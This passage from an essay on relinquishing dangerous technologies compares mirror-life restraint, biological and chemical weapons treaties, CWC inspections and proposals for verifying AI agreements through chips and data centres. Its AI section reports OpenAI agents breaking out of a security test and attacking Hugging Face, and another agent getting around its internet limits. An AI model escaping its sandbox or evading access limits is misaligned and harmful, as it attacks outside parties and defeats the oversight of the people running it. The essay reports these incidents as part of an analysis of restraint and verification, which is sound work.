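Evans et al. (2025) want research to proceed through agreed decision points, where scientists would stop and assess the next step. *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (2025), in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this approach as lying between permission and prohibition. Sven Klussmann, a drug-company founder, also warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

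#### From a warning to rules

After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the one there on recombinant DNA, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Scientists then discussed mirror life in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, and the US National Academies held a workshop on it. On 9 March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, said in a brief that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

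The July 2026 American policy contains the first financial penalty, in a footnote that adds "creation of mirror organisms" to the research that federal money may not support. Also in July, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from making mirror life, and The Economist has called for controls on orders of unusual biochemical components, according to KZ24. Experts met again in Singapore on 28 September.

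No government has yet made creating mirror life a crime. Leaders of the campaign against it wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped and no scientist still held the goal. They could not know about secret work, but the field is small and the equipment is specialised. Even Zhu, their most prominent critic, says he has joined a voluntary effort to prevent the creation of harmful organisms of either handedness.

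#### Is this what Joy proposed?

Giving up mirror life is the closest any group of scientists has come to relinquishment. The research was civilian and had respectable aims, and its product would copy itself. Some of the scientists who gave it up had wanted to build it. They stopped at least a decade before it would have been possible, much earlier in the technology's development than fission physicists were when they tried to stop in 1939.

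The scientists' commitment differs from Joy's definition in one important way, because they gave up making an organism but not learning about it. They published 299 pages on how feasible and how dangerous it would be to make. Without that report, few colleagues would have believed them, but it also helps anyone who wants to make the organism know where to start. Their commitment is also conditional, but its condition is much harder to meet than the one in Berg's letter, because whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof.

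Scientists have also given up little so far. Nobody was close to success, no company depended on the research, and most of the medical benefits are available from molecules that remain legal. The commitment will become harder to keep if synthetic cells made from natural molecules start to work and the remaining obstacles look like ordinary engineering.

### Restraint in artificial intelligence

Since 2023 people have called for restraint in artificial intelligence more loudly than in any other field Joy worried about. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No laboratory did. In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that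 outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

Like the statement on mirror life, the October 2025 statement calls for a ban that ends only when someone has shown that the technology is safe, but the two differ in who signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, signed the 2025 statement, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. A further letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026 with a comment from Alex Zhao, the OpenAI researcher who compared AI with the Trinity test.

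In 2023 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It weakened this policy in February 2026, when Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Joliot-Curie's group had reasoned in the same way about fission in 1939.

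AI companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after accidents. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described in *Path to Astra* (2026) a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused much of the remaining work on its most capable models and said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI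 pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The companies gave something up in these halts, since OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. But both companies paused so that they could continue more safely, whereas a scientist who relinquishes a technology does not expect to resume. Joy would have wanted the companies to ask whether they should build such systems at all. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to coordinate its speed, with outside evaluators inside each company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

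### What the cases that held have in common

| Case | Who stopped | What they gave up | How long | Who enforced it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists | Two types of experiment | Seven months | Nobody | Graded containment rules |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Making the virus more transmissible | One year | Nobody | The researchers' own decision |
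| American virus funding, 2014 | US government | Paying for some experiments on three kinds of virus | Three years, with exemptions | Funding agencies | Review of each project |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Most scientists, then many governments | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Continuing, after a breach in 2018 | National courts and regulators | Still in force |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists who had worked towards it, and their colleagues | Making mirror bacteria | Continuing | Nobody yet | Still in force |
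| American virus funding, 2025 | US government | Paying for research with seven kinds of result | Continuing | Funding agencies | Still in force |
| AI training, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Some training, testing and use of models | Weeks, or until new safeguards are ready | The companies | New safeguards, in the cases that have ended |

The voluntary halts that held covered work that scientists could identify. Berg's letter described particular experiments, and the bird flu researchers knew exactly which work they were halting. Biologists would also know if they were trying to make a mirror bacterium, although it is unclear whether a halt on that work would include mirror ribosomes. But scientists disagree about which research the 2025 American ban covers, and laboratories have stopped tuberculosis research that may pose little risk.

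Few people could do the forbidden work, and most of them relied on the same journals and funders, so a breach was likely to be discovered and to harm the career of the person responsible. This did not stop He Jiankui, because the technique had become easy enough for one determined scientist with a small team and private money.

The scientists who stopped could also do other research in their fields. Molecular biologists could do other gene-splicing experiments in 1974, flu researchers could study natural strains, and chemists can still make mirror-image drugs. Nobody had to close a laboratory or a company. An AI company that stopped training better models would give up its main product while its competitors kept improving theirs.

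Most of the people who asked for a halt would have to observe it themselves. Berg had dropped his experiment before he wrote to anyone else, and Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell. Their colleagues could not dismiss them as outsiders who misunderstood the science or had nothing to lose.

Nearly all of the halts also came with a way to end them, which helps explain why scientists agreed to them. This is a problem for Joy's argument, because he wanted some knowledge left alone permanently. The only open-ended voluntary halt that nobody is known to have broken is the one on creating mirror life. It is less than two years old, and no biologist can yet create mirror life.

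## Can a state's renunciation of weapons be a model for commercial research?

Joy knew that his weapons precedents did not exactly fit genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). He wrote that in 1945 a government could do its atomic weapons research in national laboratories such as Los Alamos and keep the results secret for as long as possible. He found it hard to imagine confining GNR research to such places, because companies stood to make so much money from it. Commercial and military uses were also harder to separate in GNR than in nuclear technology.

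Joy treated commercial research as a problem for inspectors, who would have many more places to visit. But commercial development also changes who has to agree to stop and what they lose by stopping. Soldiers keep their jobs when a president orders an army to destroy its biological weapons, but a biotechnology company that gives up genetic engineering may have nothing left to sell.

### Who would have to stop, and what would they lose?

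Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons was about as easy as giving up a weapon can be. He could make it for the whole country, and no industry lost a market. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, which officials considered a better deterrent. It was difficult, however, to prove to other governments that the Army had really stopped.

The success of any proposal to give up a technology depends partly on how many separate governments, companies or people have to agree, whether they keep something else that does the same job, and how much income they lose. It also depends on whether an inspector can tell forbidden work from lawful work, and whether outsiders can see the work without help from the people doing it.

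The table gives rough answers for the three kinds of weapon Joy discussed and the three fields he feared. The answers for genetic engineering are based on the broad reading of his proposal, in which people give up the whole field. The answers for nanotechnology cover only the molecular assemblers he worried about, which nobody has built.

| Technology | Who must agree | Substitute | Income lost | Can inspectors tell forbidden from lawful work? | Visible from outside? |
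|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states that have them, and others that could build them | Nothing deters as well | Little | Mostly, by tracking uranium and plutonium | Yes, especially large plants and tests |
| Biological weapons | Governments, and any small group with the skill | Nuclear or conventional weapons, for some states | Little | Often not, since vaccine makers use the same equipment | Rarely |
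| Chemical weapons | Governments, with help from the companies that make the ingredients | Conventional weapons | Little, since the ingredients stay on sale | Fairly well, from lists of chemicals and quantities | Large plants and stockpiles, but not small laboratories |
| Genetic engineering | Thousands of laboratories and companies | Older methods, for some products | Very large | Only by judging purpose | Rarely |
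| Molecular assemblers | Unknown | Ordinary manufacturing | None yet | Unknown, since nobody knows how to build one | Unknown |
| Advanced AI | A few companies that train the largest models, and many that adapt smaller ones | Existing models | Some companies' main product | With difficulty, since the same chips train models and run them | The largest training sites, but not small ones |

The number of parties, the availability of a substitute and the lost income affect whether people will agree to stop, while the last two columns cover whether anyone can check that they have. Biological weapons were easy to give up, but compliance is hard to check, so Nixon could renounce them in one announcement and the Soviet Union could cheat for more than 15 years. The most advanced AI is nearly the opposite, because its training sites are easier to find than a germ laboratory but the companies that own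 them would lose far more by stopping.

The ability to monitor a weapon is not enough to make states give it up. Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the six to monitor, yet only South Africa has built its own and then dismantled them. It did so around 1990, when its government no longer thought it needed them.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose a government is 99 percent likely to keep a promise not to develop something. If 100 groups are each just as likely to abstain, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them abstain is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so at least one will probably go ahead. For a 99 percent chance that all 100 abstain, each group would have to be about 99.99 percent reliable.

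A promise also becomes less likely to hold the longer it must last, as it does when more parties must keep it. If the 99 percent is the chance of keeping the promise for one year, even a single government has only about a 60 percent chance of keeping it for 50 years, and Joy wanted some knowledge left alone permanently.

The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently, but they affect one another. A law or a frightening accident might lead all of them to stop together. If they always acted alike, the chance that everyone abstained would return to 99 percent, and in the other 1 percent of cases all 100 would go ahead at once.

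Competition can push the other way, because if 99 out of 100 companies abstain, the last one has the market to itself. In the worst case, each company has only a 1 percent chance of going ahead, but exactly one always does, so there is no chance that they all abstain. When each company is 99 percent likely to abstain, the chance that all of them do can therefore be anywhere from zero to 99 percent, depending on how their decisions are related.

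How much a single breach matters depends on the technology. He Jiankui's 2018 experiment did not end the restraint on editing the genes of future children, and edited genes pass only from parent to child. An engineered virus could spread far beyond the group that released it. Joy worried most about things that copy themselves, for which one failure in 100 might be enough to cause widespread harm.

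Voluntary restraint that would be enough for one government may be poor protection when a whole industry has to observe it. The companies need a shared constraint, and the obvious candidate is a law enforced by inspectors.

### What the weapons treaties leave alone

A law would have to define what companies must give up, and the treaties Joy cited help less with this than he supposed. He wrote that "we have embodied our relinquishment" of biological and chemical weapons in the conventions of 1972 and 1993, but both treaties ban work for weapons purposes and leave the underlying science legal. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention allows any germ, in types and amounts suited to a peaceful purpose, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for poisons.

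Under the CWC, a chemist may study how nerve agents work, publish the results and, with permission, make small amounts to test a gas mask or an antidote. Nerve agents kill by blocking an enzyme that some Alzheimer's drugs block more gently, so a ban on studying how the agents work could have deprived patients of a treatment.

The treaty also helps to spread chemical knowledge. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements it, inspects factories and promotes the peaceful use of chemistry. OPCW (2025) reported that in 2024 it held 97 training and support activities for 2,765 experts from around the world.

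When Joy wrote, most governments had already promised not to develop diseases as weapons. He also proposed that people leave certain knowledge undiscovered. Neither the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention nor the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention contains anything like that, so they are precedents only for the part of his proposal that was already law.

Joy mentioned a closer precedent, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, only as a disappointment. The treaty would forbid all nuclear explosions, so weapon designers could not learn from them. Because the ban would apply whatever an explosion's purpose, inspectors would not have to guess at intentions, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can detect most explosions. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and it has never taken effect, although most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s. American designers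 have since relied on computer simulations and smaller experiments. A ban on experiments limits knowledge less as simulations improve, and Joy expected genetics to move onto computers too.

Governments have also tried to limit knowledge by keeping it secret, even when private citizens produce it. Since 1946, American law has treated the design of atomic weapons as secret unless the government releases it. In March 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Despite the secrecy law, the article's author had worked this out largely from public sources. The court order only delayed the article, because the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material.

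### How inspectors check private chemical plants

The best reply on Joy's behalf is that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have been visiting private companies since 1997, in a competitive industry full of trade secrets, which he thought would be difficult. Joy cited the treaty as an example of relinquishment but did not mention that it had largely solved the problem of trade secrets for chemical companies.

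The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how much lawful use they have. The definitions below come from the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), and the inspection counts from its annual report. The last column gives the average number of inspector working days per visit.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit |
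|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that can help make weapons and have some lawful uses, but not on a large commercial scale | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that can help make weapons but that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 10 | 10 |
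| Other plants | Factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals | Most of the organic chemical industry | 137 | 8 |

Each government collects information from its companies and declares it to the OPCW. In Britain a national authority does this. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the authority's work on declarations, inspections and licences. Governments must report each year's activities by the end of the following March, and must declare in advance any plans for handling the scheduled chemicals.

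Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory that makes none of the scheduled chemicals must still be declared if it produced more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals in a year. The limit is 30 tonnes for a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because many chemical weapons contain those elements. Factories that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. The rules cover plants whose owners never intended to make anything dangerous, because a plant that can make a pesticide might also be able to make a nerve agent.

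Inspectors then visit a selection of sites to check the declarations. To protect trade secrets, inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and hosts may cover unrelated equipment. If the inspectors analyse a sample, they can set the instrument to report only matches with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that it can show whether a nerve agent is present without revealing the company's recipe.

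The OPCW also protects governments' secrets. Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, and the organisation's report for 2024 still calls one of them only "a State Party" because its government asked not to be named.

By August 2025 the inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW. They had also confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of weapons that governments had declared. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The number of industrial inspections fell during the pandemic. India (2025) complained to the treaty's annual conference that only 210 were planned for 2026, and asked for a return to the earlier 241 in 2027.

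Companies accepted all this partly because they gave up no product they wanted to sell, and because joining the treaty protected their trade. Parties to the treaty may not trade chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2 with countries that have not joined, so American chemical manufacturers supported ratification in 1997 partly to protect their exports. Joy proposed better protection for companies' intellectual property, but he did not suggest a similar benefit for giving up a line of research.

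#### What the inspectors miss

The system depends on governments submitting their declarations and telling the truth in them. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 countries with activities to declare for 2024, of which 69 met the deadline. The others filed up to a year late. It also lists 24 countries that declared plans for laboratories working with Schedule 1 chemicals in 2026. Russia, which Britain blamed for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, is not among them, so either it has no such laboratory or it has not declared one.

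The treaty has a stronger tool against suspected cheating than the BWC does. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. In nearly thirty years no government has requested such an inspection. Governments may fear that inspectors would find nothing and so appear to clear a guilty country, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

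Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, shows how much a dishonest declaration can hide. Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but they could never confirm that Syria had declared everything, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff have visited 20 locations since March 2025, interviewed people who worked on the weapons and collected about 6,000 documents. Syria may have been obliged to declare at least two of the locations. In January 2026 the new authorities handed over another 34 boxes of papers.

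Inspection made cheating more difficult. Syria gave up all of its declared chemical weapons, and inspectors who doubted its declaration kept questioning it for a decade. Nobody could do as much about Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, in the 1970s.

The Chemical Weapons Convention would be less help against the individuals and small groups Joy feared. The Japanese cult that released sarin in Tokyo in 1995 would not have declared its production. Controls on the sale of ingredients might have hindered it, because it had to buy them from legitimate companies.

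The schedules would also be hard to apply to genetics. Chemists can put sarin on a list because every molecule of it has the same structure, but many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Companies that make DNA to order already check requests against known dangerous sequences, which is useful, but such a list cannot include a dangerous sequence that someone has just designed.

### McGinnis's case against banning AI

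Chemical companies could accept inspectors because nobody was asking them to stop doing chemistry. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) took Joy's proposal, as applied to artificial intelligence, to mean abandoning the technologies that could lead to machines with general human abilities. He argued that governments would have to turn this into specific legal prohibitions, and that these would be "certain to be ineffective", at least with the technology and international politics of the time.

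McGinnis first argued that if the United States alone gave up AI, hostile governments would have a greater incentive to develop it, because computing power was becoming central to warfare. He also thought the rest of the world would be worse off, since American power helped keep the peace. A worldwide agreement would avoid that problem but would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, which Iran and North Korea had shown to be very difficult.

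McGinnis thought that AI would be much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb involves relatively few technologies and takes a great deal of equipment and money. There are many possible routes to advanced AI, and researchers will probably discover more. He wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage", and that colleges with ordinary budgets were already doing it. Even a government that wanted to ban the work only within its own borders would therefore struggle, especially as the results could be profitable in many industries.

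He was equally doubtful about the oath. He expected many scientists to refuse it because they did not share Joy's forecasts, and governments would not let their scientists honour it if national defence depended on computing. Private companies would pay scientists well to break it. Even willing scientists would struggle to keep it, because they could not predict which discoveries would advance AI.

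McGinnis called the oath Joy's principal idea for carrying out relinquishment, which is unfair, since Joy asked for inspections and meant the oath to support them. But McGinnis's last point about the oath also applies to inspections, because an inspector cannot enforce a ban on discoveries that lead to dangerous AI if nobody knows which ones do.

McGinnis wanted the government to fund research on "friendly" AI, meaning systems that would not harm people, instead of imposing a ban. Panels of scientists would choose the projects, as they do for American medical research. If friendly systems stayed ahead in computing power, they might help to prevent dangers from other AI systems. He admitted that this approach was not guaranteed to succeed.

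#### How well has the argument lasted?

The biological weapons case somewhat supports McGinnis's argument against acting alone, since the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its programme after Nixon gave up the American one. But no evidence shows that Nixon's restraint caused the Soviet decision. McGinnis also overstated the difficulty of nuclear verification when he claimed that international institutions were not capable of it, since inspectors have helped keep the number of nuclear states low.

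McGinnis was right in 2010 that AI research could be done in a garage. Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained the image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI. He did it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two graphics cards made for computer games.

The most advanced work can no longer be done in a bedroom. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the biggest operating site, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Very few companies can afford a site like this, and none can easily hide one, because satellites can photograph its power and cooling equipment.

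Training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, whereas Joy expected "knowledge alone" to be enough. One company in Taiwan makes most of these chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. This concentrated supply makes chips more like uranium in 1946 than like germs. Lilienthal's board wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines, but governments might be able to keep track of chips without owning the factories.

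### Checking AI through chips and data centres

Since 2025 researchers have worked out in some detail how governments might check an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and use. It starts from the physical equipment. Chips sit on circuit boards called accelerators, the boards go into servers, and connected servers form clusters inside a data centre. Unlike ideas, all of this equipment can be counted by inspectors.

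*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit data centres and use each chip's unique identifier to check that all the right chips are there. It rates this as highly feasible within a year. Countries could then jointly watch the gates and fences to make sure nobody carried chips out, which the paper considers feasible within two years.

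START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, is the model for monitoring factory gates. Under the treaty, American inspectors stayed near a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips would be harder to monitor than missiles because a board full of them fits in a rucksack.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has secretly moved 1 percent of its chips and replaced them with fakes. If inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. They would therefore catch the company about 95 percent of the time, whether it had 10,000 chips or a million. The same arithmetic makes voluntary restraint by many companies unreliable, but here it helps the inspectors.

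Other proposals would use the chips themselves for monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a classification of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites work on chips with built-in controls and on checking where a chip is. One location check sends the chip a coded signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to one continent had not moved to another, though it would not give an address.

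Counting and locating chips does not show what they are being used for, though. The same chips can train a new model or answer the public's questions with an old one, so AI has its own dual-use problem. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, suggested that chips could store occasional fingerprints of the model they were training. An inspector could compare these with the company's own training record to check whether the company had left anything out. Like the instrument that reports only chemical weapons, such a system might reveal whether a company had broken the rules without exposing how its model worked, but nobody has yet tried one on a government determined to cheat.

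If this worked, an agreement could limit the size of training runs regardless of their purpose. Such a limit would be closer to relinquishment as Joy defined it than either of the weapons treaties he praised. Like the nuclear test ban, it would forbid an experiment, so nobody would learn what a larger model could do.

McGinnis's claim that nobody could verify limits on AI is therefore too strong for the largest systems. His argument about incentives is harder to answer. Verification would reassure a government or company that wanted to stop and feared its rivals would not, but it would not persuade one that wanted to get ahead. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were temporary and self-imposed.

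#### Open models and cheaper training

The checks also have a technical weakness, because they apply to training, and most uses of AI do not involve training a large model. A finished model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers it acquires during training. Several companies publish their models' weights, and anybody can download and adapt them. Adapting a model takes much less computing than training one, so it can be done at a site too small for inspectors to notice. Joy remarked that ideas cannot be put back in the box, and the same is true of published weights.

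Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Others are trying to spread training across many ordinary sites connected by the internet. This is slower than using one large data centre and has so far produced much weaker models than the best, but a company that wanted to avoid inspection could build on it.

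Training methods are improving too. Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 of the same chips 40 months from now. An agreement that covered only sites with more than 100,000 chips would soon no longer cover the training of such a model.

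Governments would probably have to keep lowering the limit if they wanted to stop a particular capability and not just slow down the leading companies. Each reduction would extend the agreement to more sites, including universities and businesses with no interest in dangerous AI, and would make inspections more intrusive and the agreement less popular. If the limit fell far enough, inspectors would be looking for a few computers in somebody's garage, as McGinnis predicted.
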